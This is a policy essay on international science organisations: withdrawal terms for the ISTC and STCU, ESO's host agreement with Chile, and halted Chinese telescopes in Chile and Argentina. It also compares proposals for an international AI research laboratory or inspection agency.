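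Both sides may be right about different years. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, a generally critical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, acknowledges that short research contracts were some weapons scientists' only income in the early 1990s. By the mid-2000s Russia could pay its scientists, and the grants were more likely to subsidise institutes that would have survived anyway.

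### Why Russia left

President Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the centre on 11 August 2010 and gave no explanation. Russian officials had prepared for the withdrawal by pressing, at a board meeting in December 2009, for a statement that scientists in the former Soviet Union had "regained much of their potential". Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the centre's creation and was by then Russia's ambassador in Washington, told The Moscow Times that "the mission has been accomplished".

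Russia had almost $500 billion in currency reserves by then, which supported Kislyak's argument. Pride and secrecy probably mattered too. Foreign aid was an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s, and the Russian security service worried that scientists might reveal secrets to their American colleagues. Western governments wanted Russia to pay for more of the projects while the centre kept its tax and customs privileges. Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was that nobody in the Russian government would take responsibility for the centre. Its patron, the state nuclear company Rosatom, had become more interested in business at home and abroad. Yevgeny Avrorin, who had welcomed Baker to his laboratory in 1992, urged the government to stay, but scientists no longer had much political influence.

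Russia issued the decree when its relations with the United States were better than they had been for several years. The two countries had signed the New START treaty on nuclear weapons only four months earlier, so a quarrel between them does not explain the timing. Clauses that protect an organisation during a dispute would have been little help, because the host had lost interest.

Russia withdrew slowly. It still attended the ISTC's board meeting in December 2010 and did not formally notify the other parties until July 2011. The centre's director, Adriaan van der Meer, wanted several years to wind down 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million. He largely got that time, since the Moscow office stayed open until July 2015, more than a year after Russia annexed Crimea. The treaty required only six months' notice, so the rest of that time depended on Russian goodwill.

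### What moved to Kazakhstan

The centre had about $95 million of projects in other former Soviet states, which gave it a reason to continue. But when Russia left, the centre lost roughly 60 per cent of its current work by value, as well as access to most of the institutes it was founded to help.

The move was easier because any former Soviet state that joined the centre had to give it the same legal status, tax exemptions, immunities and inspection rights as Russia did. Kazakhstan had joined in the 1990s, so it already owed the centre most of what a host-country agreement normally provides. The founders presumably wrote the membership requirement so that projects could run smoothly in several countries, but it also gave the centre several possible hosts when Russia left.

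The clause did not cover premises, which Russia alone had to supply free of charge. Kazakhstan housed the centre at Nazarbayev University and planned to move it to a building from the international exhibition in Astana, according to Kazinform's *ISTC to be headquartered at EXPO complex in Astana*.

A new treaty took longer. The members initialled a text in June 2015, as the ISTC's *Kazakhstan becomes home to International Science and Technology Center* (2015) reported, and signed it that December. It took effect only on 14 December 2017, according to the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement on the Continuation of the Activities* (2016). The centre therefore relied on a treaty that still placed its headquarters in Russia for more than two years after the Moscow office closed.

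The centre transferred the records of its Russian work to two Russian archives, one of them for the nuclear industry, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Unless it kept copies, the centre would now need Russian permission to consult them, as would anyone who wants to know what two decades of grants achieved. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory's archives are inviolable wherever they are, but the 1992 treaty gave the Moscow centre no such protection.

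### The Kyiv centre during the war

The Kyiv centre had offices outside Ukraine long before it needed refuge there. It has branches in Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan, as well as regional offices in Dnipro, Kharkiv and Lviv. In September 2025 its board met in Chisinau, Moldova, and the centre trained emergency medical workers in Azerbaijan with EU money. It has also worked with its funders to help Ukrainian scientists displaced by the war.

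Russia has also attacked the centre's reputation. In 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry accused it of distributing grants for Pentagon research on biological weapons. China repeated the charge, but Western governments and the centre rejected it. An organisation that pays former weapons scientists is an easy target for such accusations because some of the people it funds did once work on biological weapons.

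The centre's funders caused a more immediate problem. American representatives attended the Chisinau meeting, which approved $16.2 million for 2025. Less than four months later, on 7 January 2026, Trump signed a memorandum ordering American agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), 35 of them are outside the United Nations and 31 are within it. The memorandum's official text in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine.

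It also names the United Nations University, a research and teaching organisation based in Tokyo, and the International Law Commission, which is drafting the guidelines on disputes involving international organisations. For UN bodies, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part in them and funding them "to the extent permitted by law".

The State Department called the listed bodies redundant, mismanaged, wasteful or a threat to American sovereignty, but did not say which faults applied to which organisations. The Moscow centre's successor in Astana has a similar purpose but is not on the list, so a general policy on such work probably doesn't explain the choice. Euromaidan Press mentions the decision alongside Russia's accusations but offers no evidence that the accusations influenced it. Trump's review of other organisations was still under way when he signed the memorandum.

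The European Union was still funding the Kyiv centre, so the centre did not have to close when the United States decided to withdraw. But the United States had provided 72 per cent of the money for projects through the Kyiv centre between 1995 and 2000, compared with only about 45 per cent through the Moscow centre. Two senior Western officials told the Kyiv Post that they saw a tangible risk in the withdrawal (*Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog*).

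### The terms of leaving

Any party to the Moscow centre's treaty could leave on six months' written notice, without giving a reason or having stayed for a minimum period. By contrast, a member that leaves the fusion project ITER during construction still owes its whole share of the construction cost. Schweitzer writes that the founders of the Kyiv centre largely copied the Moscow one, so the Kyiv centre's members can probably leave just as quickly. If so, a notice sent in January 2026 would have taken effect that July.

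Russia's failure to ratify made only a limited difference, because the protocol on provisional application also allowed withdrawal after six months. Ratification might have slowed Medvedev, since he would probably have needed parliament's approval to leave a treaty it had ratified.

Russia, as host, could leave the Moscow treaty as quickly as any other party, although its departure did far more damage. Spain, by contrast, must give the European Molecular Biology Laboratory at least three years to leave Barcelona. The Moscow treaty stated that the headquarters "shall be located in the Russian Federation", and changing that required every party's written agreement. While Russia remained a party, the others could not amend the treaty to move the centre without its consent. They also could not force Russia into arbitration over the terms of its exit, because the treaty provided only for consultation.

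It also set no compulsory contributions. Each funder chose its projects and decided how much to pay, so a government could cut off future money without leaving. This probably made the centres easier to found, and it let Washington concentrate on the scientists who worried it most. But a director could count on a funder's money only for projects the funder had already agreed to support.

The founders also had no agreed way to decide when the centre's work was finished. The treaty provided for one review, after two years. Schweitzer had expected the centre to last about ten years, and later joined those who urged it to continue. The State Department eventually developed a test for individual institutes, which could "graduate" from American support once they paid salaries regularly and attracted money from elsewhere. A similar test in the treaty would have given Russia and the funders something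 to measure before either side declared the work finished, and could have given the centre time to plan its move before Medvedev signed his decree.

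## Telescopes in the southern hemisphere: multilateral and bilateral hosting compared

Russia could leave the Moscow science centre it hosted by giving six months' notice. For its first three decades in Chile, the European Southern Observatory (ESO) was not much safer, because Chile could end their agreement on twelve months' notice. ESO now has much better terms, won during a dispute in which Chilean police forced their way onto one of its mountains.

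Astronomy offers the closest available comparison between facilities owned by many states and facilities arranged between two partners. ESO and the Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) are treaty organisations, and China is a member of SKAO. China also planned an observatory in Chile with a local university and nearly finished a radio telescope in Argentina with three public bodies there. Both projects stopped in 2025 after the United States objected, while ESO and SKAO continued. This seems to favour multilateral ownership, but the cases also differ in other ways.

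### ESO's first agreement with Chile

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden founded ESO in 1962 because the largest telescopes of the time could see little of the southern sky. Their convention, reprinted in ESO's *Basic Texts* (2012), used CERN's formula for assessed contributions and required a unanimous vote on where to build. They chose Chile, where the Andes have more than 300 clear nights a year, and signed a host-country agreement in November 1963. Chile did not join ESO, so it had no vote in the Council that decided what to build there.

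The agreement gave ESO the same immunities as the UN's economic commission for Latin America, which has its offices in Santiago. These immunities protected ESO's property from expropriation and from interference by the government, the courts or the legislature. Either side could take a dispute to three arbitrators. ESO was also exempt from Chilean labour law (Barandiaran 2015, *Reaching for the Stars?*). In 1966 the two sides added a ban on mining around La Silla, ESO's first observatory, unless Chile's head of state allowed it.

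ESO stayed in Chile after the military coup of 1973. In 1988 General Pinochet's government gave it 725 square kilometres around Cerro Paranal, a mountain in the Atacama Desert, on the condition that it begin building its Very Large Telescope there within five years. The Very Large Telescope consists of four telescopes, each with a mirror 8.2 metres across, that can work separately or together.

### The dispute over Paranal

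Chile returned to democracy in 1990. The next year its government told ESO that it wanted to amend the 1963 agreement, citing the plans for Paranal. Politicians also began to ask what Chile gained from foreign observatories that its own astronomers could rarely use.

In April 1993 a Chilean family sued the state and ESO, claiming to own 22 square kilometres of the site, including the summit. The state had registered the land as its own in 1977, under the dictatorship. ESO considered the land's ownership an internal Chilean matter, so it claimed immunity and refused to take part in the case.

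A judge stopped construction of ESO's Paranal observatory for 27 days in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dispute Threatens Observatory Project in Chile* (1994). A congressional committee was also investigating the gift of land. Some of its members claimed that one of the diplomatic letters extending ESO's immunities to Paranal had been falsified, but the foreign ministry denied this. Members also put the observatory's tax breaks at $200 million. ESO's representative warned that the telescope might go to Namibia instead.

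By February 1995 ESO had committed about 70 per cent of the telescope's expected cost of 570 million German marks, according to ESO (1995). That month Chile's foreign minister publicly confirmed ESO's immunity, but on 30 March a court official and police officers still forced their way onto the site to enforce another order to stop work. ESO reported that the order would have made it pay to demolish anything it built afterwards. ESO's *Violation of International Law on Paranal* (1995) called the entry "very serious and unprecedented".

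The treaty bound Chile as a whole, but the ministry that had promised to respect it did not control the judges. ESO could have demanded arbitration, but an award would probably have come too late to keep construction on schedule. It negotiated instead, and the two sides signed a new agreement on 18 April, nineteen days after the police arrived. The talks had begun before the incident, since the two sides had initialled a text in late 1994, but the incident may have hastened the settlement.

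The day after the signing, the Council of ESO's member states complained of continuing problems with customs clearance and the accreditation of staff. It also set up a group to look for other sites for some or all of the telescope, according to ESO (1995). The agreement took effect only after the two sides exchanged ratifications in December 1996. The lawsuit eventually failed, and the telescope began regular observations in 1999. ESO had expected the first of the telescope's four parts to be observing by late 1997, but it is unclear how much of the delay the dispute caused.

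### What Chile and ESO gained

Chilean astronomers gained a right to as much as 10 per cent of the observing time on every ESO telescope. Reviewers grade each proposal from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (useless), and Chilean proposals that score better than 3 get time until the quota is full, even if European proposals score higher. On the Very Large Telescope, at least half of the quota must go to joint projects with astronomers from ESO's member countries. Chileans can also compete for further time on equal terms. Ten per cent of the time on four telescopes is equivalent to 40 per cent of the time on one, and ESO pays for it.

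The agreement also required ESO to bring its rules for local staff into line with the main principles of Chilean labour law, including the right to bargain collectively. ESO kept its immunity from Chilean labour courts. If ESO's internal appeals do not settle a dispute and the International Labour Organization's tribunal has no jurisdiction, three arbitrators decide it, and Chile and ESO each appoint one.

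In return, Chile confirmed that ESO's immunities cover all its present and future property in the country. The notice period for ending the agreement rose from one year to three. If the agreement ends for a reason attributable to Chile, Chile must compensate ESO for the buildings and other fixed installations it leaves behind, and arbitrators set the amount if they can't agree. This is stronger protection than the Moscow centre had or the European Molecular Biology Laboratory has in Spain, where the agreement provides for notice but not compensation.

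Barandiaran credits the settlement with helping Chilean astronomy grow quickly but considers its terms too generous to the observatories. Local institutions get 15 per cent of the time on telescopes in Hawaii and 20 per cent in Spain, and Chile forgoes a 19 per cent value added tax on the observatories' spending. To outbid Spain for ESO's next project, the Extremely Large Telescope, the Chilean government gave ESO land it had taken from the Catholic University of the North, which later became China's partner.

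Even the new agreement cannot guarantee that a site stays dark, because Chile and ESO have promised to protect the sky above the observatories only by measures "within their competence". The energy company AES Andes planned a 3,000-hectare industrial complex near Paranal, which ESO saw as a serious threat to its telescopes. The company dropped the project in January 2026 for commercial reasons, to concentrate on renewable energy and storage, according to Swissinfo's *Observatório astronômico europeu celebra cancelamento de projeto de hidrogênio verde no Chile*.

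### China and Australia in SKAO

Two of SKAO's members, Australia and China, were in a dispute almost as soon as the organisation existed. In 2020 China began to restrict imports of Australian products, including barley and wine. It dropped its duties on barley in August 2023 and those on wine in March 2024. In 2021, the year China joined SKAO, two of the organisation's three host countries, Australia and Britain, formed the AUKUS defence pact with the United States, largely with China in mind. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* reported that year that Australia had complained of Chinese intelligence ships off its coast.

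The dispute does not appear to have affected SKAO. China ratified the convention in April 2021 and took its seat on the Council that June, according to SKAO. Australia could not have voted against this, because the convention had already invited China to join. In December 2022 China signed an agreement to pay for a key component as an in-kind contribution, according to Lin's *China Contributes to SKA Construction* (2022). In 2025 a Chinese data centre became the first outside Europe to pass SKAO's integration test, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Adds Cutting-edge Tech to Global SKA Telescope Network* (2025). More than two years after construction began in Australia, a Chinese delegation toured the site with delegations from eleven other countries, according to SKAO's *International cooperation demonstrated at Australian SKA site*.

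The trade dispute between China and Australia was a mild test of SKAO's treaty, because neither government had an obvious reason to extend it to astronomy. Construction in Australia began only in late 2022, so for most of the dispute there was little on the site to obstruct. Ling's *Will the largest telescope project on Earth become part of China's Belt* reports that China's first instruments for the project were dishes for South Africa, over which Australian customs had no authority. The case does show that the two countries were willing to start a long project together during a dispute, which is encouraging.

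### The Chinese observatory in Chile

China's National Astronomical Observatories signed a memorandum with the Catholic University of the North in November 2016, according to AidData, which tracks Chinese finance abroad. The Chilean state seemed pleased, and its investment agency, InvestChile, wrote in *China to install megaproject in Chile* that the observatory and a science park could together bring in more than $320 million. In January 2023 the partners agreed to build a telescope on a site of 25 square kilometres on Cerro Ventarrones, in the same region as Paranal. The telescope was meant to study objects close to the Earth, according to El País' *China y EEUU chocan por un proyecto clave en Chile* (2025).

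A telescope that can track an asteroid may also be able to track a satellite. Newsweek reported in December 2024 that the observatory could do research for China's military space programme, and that the agreement left the Chilean partners largely uninformed. The American ambassador, Bernadette Meehan, also warned about satellite tracking. In March 2025 Chile's foreign ministry said that its lawyers were studying the agreement and that the project was "under review, it is not canceled" (AFP, 2025). Chile had suspended the project by late April, when the Chinese ambassador, Niu Qingbao, accused Washington of interfering in Chile's right to choose its partners (AP, *China lashes out at US as tensions escalate over a space observatory*).

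Chile cancelled the project for good in January 2026. The foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, denied that American pressure was the cause and gave two legal reasons, according to Infobae's *Chile canceló un polémico proyecto astronómico impulsado por China* (2026). First, an international observatory in Chile needs either an agreement between states or the authorisation of the University of Chile, and this one had neither. Second, the ministry responsible for public land had granted the site for a different purpose.

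These objections look genuine. The University of Chile's special powers are well established, and Congress considered removing them in the 1990s but kept them. But the Chilean state promoted the project for years despite the legal problem, and the formal review came only after the American warnings had begun. American pressure probably led to the close examination of the agreement, and the legal problem probably made it easy for Chile to cancel the observatory.

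People also questioned whether the state had properly handed over the land at Paranal, but the foreign ministry defended ESO's position because Chile had a treaty to honour, whereas it had no such duty to the Chinese observatory.

### The radio telescope in Argentina

The China-Argentina Radio Telescope (CART) has a 40-metre dish in San Juan province, western Argentina. It grew out of work that Chinese astronomers had done with the National University of San Juan since 1991, according to Segura (2024). In June 2015 one Chinese and three Argentine public bodies signed an agreement to build it, according to AidData's *Chinese Government provides USD 15 million for the China-Argentina Radio Telescope*. Harici's *US pressures Argentina and Chile to halt Chinese space projects* puts the total cost at $32 million. The Buenos Aires Times gives $350 million, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese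 contribution of $15 million.

The agreement ran out in June 2025, and President Javier Milei's government did not renew it, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government halts Chinese space radar project in Argentina*. Customs officers then seized important components, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site summarising a New York Times report. In *Argentina's move to woo Trump has derailed South America's largest radio telescope*, María Verónica Benavente, a senior official at the university, said that the telescope was 90 per cent complete and that she did not want it "to become scrap metal".

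American officials had been urging Argentina since 2021 to reconsider its work with China in space, because they worried that the dish could track American satellites and communicate with Chinese spacecraft. The university replied that the dish has no radar and is designed to observe deep space, according to DW's *Argentina scraps plan to build radio telescope with China* (2025). That reply addresses the worry about radar tracking better than the one about communication, since a large dish can also receive signals from spacecraft.

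DW also notes that the halt coincided with a large American financial rescue of Argentina. This doesn't prove that Washington made the halt a condition of the rescue, but Milei had a strong reason to avoid annoying his lender. Diálogo Américas' *How China's Space Projects Are Prompting Greater Scrutiny Across South America* instead attributes the decision to his government's concerns about transparency, oversight and China's role in sensitive infrastructure. The magazine has links to the American military, so its account needs some caution. Argentine astronomers want to finish the telescope, and the president of their national association appealed in *Nature* for the government to do so (Orellana, 2025, *Argentina must finish building the CART radio telescope*), but Argentina had not restarted the project when the New York Times reported on it.

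### How much multilateral ownership explains

The Association of Universities for Research in Astronomy (AURA), a group of mostly American universities that manages telescopes for the US National Science Foundation, came to Chile at about the same time as ESO. It worked from the beginning with the University of Chile, which became a member. Barandiaran writes that because AURA had no treaty like ESO's, it had to deal with visa and tax problems one at a time. Observing at its first large telescope nevertheless stayed on schedule through the 1973 coup.

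| Project | Partners | Legal basis with the host | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESO in Chile | European states | Treaty; three years' notice since the 1990s settlement | Still operating |
| AURA in Chile | Mostly American universities | Partnership with the University of Chile | Still operating |
| SKAO in Australia and South Africa | Many states, including China | Treaty and host agreements | Under construction |
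| Ventarrones in Chile | Chinese observatories and a Chilean university | University agreement that Chile calls invalid | Cancelled in January 2026 |
| CART in Argentina | One Chinese and three Argentine public bodies | Agreement that expired in June 2025 | Halted when nearly complete |

AURA's record is good evidence that a telescope can last without the backing of many governments. The two Chinese projects had weaker legal foundations than the other three, which made them easy to stop. Chile could declare one agreement invalid, and Argentina only had to let the other expire. Neither had to give years of notice or compensate China under a treaty, as Chile might have to if it expelled ESO. The money already spent on CART did little to protect it. A treaty between China and Argentina alone could have made the telescope harder to stop.

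China's role is harder to separate from the form of the agreement, because no project in the comparison had both China as the main foreign partner and a sound treaty with the host. SKAO shows that American allies will accept China as one member among many, but it does not seem to have faced the kind of American pressure that Chile and Argentina did. If Washington asked Australia to keep Chinese engineers away from the site, the convention would give China a vote and a forum to complain in, but it is much less certain that Australia would refuse the request.

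Suspicion of military use also differed, partly because of who would control the instruments. SKAO's own staff operate its telescopes under a council that includes Australia, Britain and others, so China could hardly use one to track satellites in secret. Newsweek's main complaint about Ventarrones, by contrast, was that the Chilean partners knew too little. Multilateral ownership may therefore protect a project partly by giving outsiders less reason to fear it. The type of instrument also matters, because a telescope designed to watch objects near the Earth would worry a rival's armed forces whoever owned it.

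The disputes also arose in different political circumstances. ESO's crisis came in the 1990s, when no great power wanted it out of Chile and its opponents there were a family, some judges and members of Congress. Better terms for Chilean astronomers could satisfy many of these critics. The Chinese projects ran into trouble when the United States was trying to limit Chinese influence throughout the region, and a share of observing time would not have met its objection. ESO's treaty has never faced that kind of pressure, so its record doesn't show whether the treaty would withstand it.

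Chile may yet provide a better test of how much protection a treaty gives. When van Klaveren announced the cancellation, he said that Chile was willing to negotiate a general astronomy agreement with China, state to state. His model was Chile's agreement with "the European Union", by which he presumably meant ESO, a separate organisation. If China accepted and built a telescope under such a treaty, the main difference from Ventarrones would be the legal basis, since the host, the foreign partner and probably the American objection would be the same.

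## Proposals for an international AI research body, and the objections to them

The international AI laboratories that researchers and think tanks have proposed since 2021 have no treaties or buildings, unlike CERN and ITER. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has a treaty but no laboratory. Most of the proposals cite CERN as a model, but they differ on what the laboratory should do. In some, it would study the safety of models that companies have built, while in others it would build its own frontier models, which would cost far more but make it less dependent on the companies.

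### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of such an organisation. It proposes comparing them using Porter's five forces, a method that businesses use to judge how attractive a market is. Two of those forces, the bargaining power of suppliers and the threat of substitutes, would cause difficulties for a safety laboratory, because a handful of companies would supply the models it studies and governments already have national bodies, such as Britain's AISI, that they could use instead.

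Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ a great deal. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, says he wants people to consider merging the leading AI projects into a single secure and transparent one. Chatham House, a London think tank, discusses an institution that would coordinate safety research and probably not control the most capable models. It could produce safety tests, auditing tools and datasets for measuring bias, which companies may have too little commercial reason to supply. The European Commission has used the phrase to describe a series of supercomputers. A politician who endorses a CERN for AI could therefore mean a body that builds powerful models, one that tests them or one that buys computers.

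### Two proposals for shared research

The US National Security Commission on AI recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) in March 2021. A Stanford group worked out the details in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, May 2022). They wanted to put the institute at an American university, whose buildings and staff would let it open quickly. It would study AI in general, including applications and governance, so safety would be only part of its work.

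The National Science Foundation would sponsor the institute through a cooperative agreement, a kind of grant that gives the agency a continuing role. The United States would pay the start-up costs, choose the first members and appoint the chair. Other governments would contribute according to their means, in money or in hardware, data and staff. The Stanford group mentioned nine countries that already worked closely with the United States: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The members would set broad priorities, but an independent academic committee would choose the projects.

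Zhang and colleagues considered two other legal forms. One was a federally funded research centre, like the big American national laboratories, which would have steadier funding but take longer to set up and might have to keep government data from foreign researchers. The other was a foundation funded by an endowment, like those the United States and Israel created in the 1970s. The oldest of these struggles with rising research costs because nobody has added to its endowment since 1984. The group preferred the cooperative agreement mainly because it was quick and flexible, but they also suggested an endowment as a supplement.

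That choice gives up most of a treaty organisation's protection. The founding agreement would cover budgets, research security, intellectual property and data sharing, but the Stanford group did not ask for a host country's usual promises about immunity and entry. The foundation, the proposed sponsor, also stopped paying for American membership of IIASA under President Reagan. IIASA survived partly because it was in Austria and had other large contributors. If the foundation ended its support for MAIRI, the institute would lose its main sponsor through a withdrawal by its own host country.

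The proposal closest to an international AISI is the AI Safety Project, described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Several of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper presents the project as one of four possible institutions. The others are a commission to establish scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a partnership to spread access to AI.

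The Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them engineers, large computers and access to companies' models. They would test models for dangerous abilities and develop ways to train and release them safely. Everyone benefits from such research whether or not they pay for it, so Ho and colleagues expected governments and companies to underfund it. They proposed publishing the safety findings but letting members share or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions, to give governments a reason to join.

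They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, with many more countries joining later so that its results would be taken seriously around the world. They named no host country, set no formula for contributions, and thought the project need not be intergovernmental. Their conclusion was tentative, since they thought problems with model access and staff might make some other arrangement more effective. The American government also looks much less likely to help lead the project after the White House asked American companies in 2026 to withhold new models from AISI.

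### Three proposals to build frontier models

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published the most detailed European plan in early 2025. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposed a laboratory for "trustworthy general-purpose AI". The laboratory would study how models work internally and how to make them reliable, turn promising methods into large systems, and develop applications and hardware.

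The laboratory's programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as they do at the American defence research agency DARPA and its imitators. In-house teams would do the work that needs close collaboration or tight security. The founding members would be countries in the European Union and European Economic Area, plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives. Two groups of independent experts would check the laboratory's work against its mission and advise on scaling up and releasing models.

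Petropoulos and colleagues estimated that the laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, an average of €10 billion to €12 billion a year and about eight times what CERN's members pay. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money, and the laboratory would earn some by licensing its technology and renting out computers. The same think tank argued in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that anything much smaller could not compete with the leading AI companies.

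The plan's legal form is a joint undertaking, a body that the EU creates under its own treaty to carry out research. This would avoid negotiating and ratifying a new convention, but a non-EU member's place would depend more heavily on its relations with the EU. British laboratories had this problem with the EU's Horizon Europe programme after Brexit, but not with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has its own treaty.

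*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) addresses a wider group of middle-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers". Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio. The paper argues that no middle-sized country can keep up alone, because the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 and the EU 5. If such countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can restrict access, copy their data or impose bad terms, but without those models their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

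Abecassis and colleagues compare four options for a country: importing closed models, using open ones, supporting a national company or joining a multinational partnership. They favour the partnership because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. Countries could therefore share that cost, as well as the cost of having experts label training data, and run the finished model separately. They say the partnership should avoid depending on computers that are foreign-owned or in non-member countries, though it could rent some at first.

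The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026, and AISI's temporary loss of early access, supported the warning about dependence. The argument that bridge powers have enough talent is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left for American companies years ago, and "calling them home" would require matching the pay, colleagues and computers they have there.

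It is also unclear whether this would be a safety body, because the blueprint's main goals are sovereignty and competitiveness, and it treats reliable AI as a product that banks or hospitals would pay for. Another developer near the frontier could make AI safer by showing that careful methods work, but it could also increase the pressure on the others to hurry.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) try to reduce the risk that a country falling behind in a race for military supremacy will attack before its rival wins. They think disarmament would give up too much, because the models with military uses will also cure diseases and create wealth. Instead, the leader could share its model with its rival, since software can be copied at almost no cost. However, neither government would believe the other was sharing its best model.

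One proposal is to merge a leading laboratory from the United States with one from China, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the merged laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would put their AI investments into it. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would divide the computing power for running the models about equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run many copies.

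This would work only while the joint laboratory stayed ahead. Either government could use what its researchers learned there in a secret project of its own, and then neither could trust the other again. IIASA's other members helped it through the American withdrawal, but a joint AI laboratory would have no third member to keep it open. If the laboratory collapsed, each country would at least keep a copy of the latest model, which would reduce the loss but also make leaving more tempting.

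| Proposal | Main task | Home | Members | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRI (Zhang and colleagues) | General AI research and governance | An American university | The United States and its allies | The United States at first, then all members according to their means |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Technical safety research | Not specified | A small group at first, later many countries | Collective contributions, with no set formula |
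| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Trustworthy general-purpose models | An EU joint undertaking | European countries and partners such as Canada | The EU, members and companies |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Competitive frontier models | Computers mainly in member countries | Middle-sized economies | Members share the cost |
| Joint US-China laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | The world's best models | Not specified | The United States and China | Both governments |

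### Which parts of CERN to copy

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since used similar terms to describe its AI Gigafactories programme, a series of supercomputers, and its AI for Science programme, which is largely a set of competitions for Horizon Europe grants.

Holger Hoos, who also signed the bridge-power blueprint, and Morten Irgens lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they complain that neither programme resembles CERN, whose success they attribute to six features:

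- An international treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
- It takes only public money, and no company, single country or body such as the Commission controls it.
- Each member sends both a scientific and a political delegate to its council.
- Its funding is large and lasts long enough for projects that take decades.
- It concentrates people, money and equipment in one place.
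- Visiting scientists return home and take their knowledge with them.

The Commission's programmes lack most of these features. The Gigafactories spread computers across Europe without creating a central research institution, and the grants will be available only over the next few years. Neither programme sets up an independent organisation with its own treaty and council of member states. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would have more of the features, including in-house teams and a members' board, but it would take money from companies and be based on EU law.

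The list describes CERN fairly well, although CERN is becoming less dependent on public money now that private donors have promised to help pay for its next collider. But the list doesn't consider how the field of research affects recruitment. Particle physicists go to CERN because no company builds anything like the Large Hadron Collider, whereas AI researchers can join companies that already have better computers than a new laboratory would. Hoos and Irgens are probably right that a treaty would give an AI laboratory more stability than a series of grants, but a treaty would not by itself attract staff.

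A treaty laboratory would also take time to set up. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from the first proposal for CERN in December 1949 to the last founding state's ratification. At the same speed, a laboratory that governments began to negotiate now would not exist until about 2031. A joint undertaking or a university institute could open sooner, which is the best argument for accepting their weaker legal protection.

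### Whether inspectors should come first

Some people who want international control of AI think a research laboratory is the wrong place to start. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It argues that technical work should come after a political agreement. It cites the protection of the ozone layer, for which governments signed the Vienna Convention, then agreed controls in the Montreal Protocol and tightened them as experts reviewed the evidence.

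This objection has some force, because even a laboratory that does excellent research cannot stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Governments may also be tempted to fund research while they put off decisions about limits. The post's author would support a joint laboratory as part of a credible plan to pause the race and bring DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project, so the disagreement is mostly about what governments should do when no such plan exists.

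Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* puts research before regulation. It describes a cycle in which research on risks leads to recommendations, regulators act on them, and regulation then funds research on the remaining questions. Frazier thinks an international body would research risks better than national or local ones. The ozone case partly supports him, because chemists warned in 1974, eleven years before the Vienna Convention, that industrial gases could destroy ozone. But they worked at an American university, so the case is better evidence for early research than for an international laboratory.

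How much research an AI inspection agency needs depends on what it inspects. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that inspectors could look for large data centres and unusually large training runs without first settling the science of AI safety. Deciding whether a finished model is too dangerous to release is much harder, because inspectors would need tests that rival governments trusted. The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna to analyse the samples its nuclear inspectors collect. An AI agency that judged models would similarly need a research staff, or a separate institute to develop its tests.

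Inspection also requires more of governments than research does. Ho and colleagues say that states may fear that inspectors will reveal their secrets or that rivals will cheat. They describe the negotiations over verifying the ban on chemical weapons as difficult and those over biological weapons as unsuccessful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests offering countries access to the advanced chips needed for frontier models as a reward for joining, but acknowledges that building the institutions could take years or decades.

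Chips are a good incentive for countries that have to import them, but a poor one for the United States, whose companies design most of them. The United States would need another reason to accept inspectors, such as a promise that China would accept them too. A small research body could begin without that promise. Delaying the research until governments agree on inspections would be a mistake, though treating it as a substitute for inspections would be worse.

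### Whether the United States and China would take part

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and Chatham House thinks the rivalry between the two countries makes it harder to found a new international institution now than after the Second World War. The two governments have mostly acted separately so far, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization without the United States.

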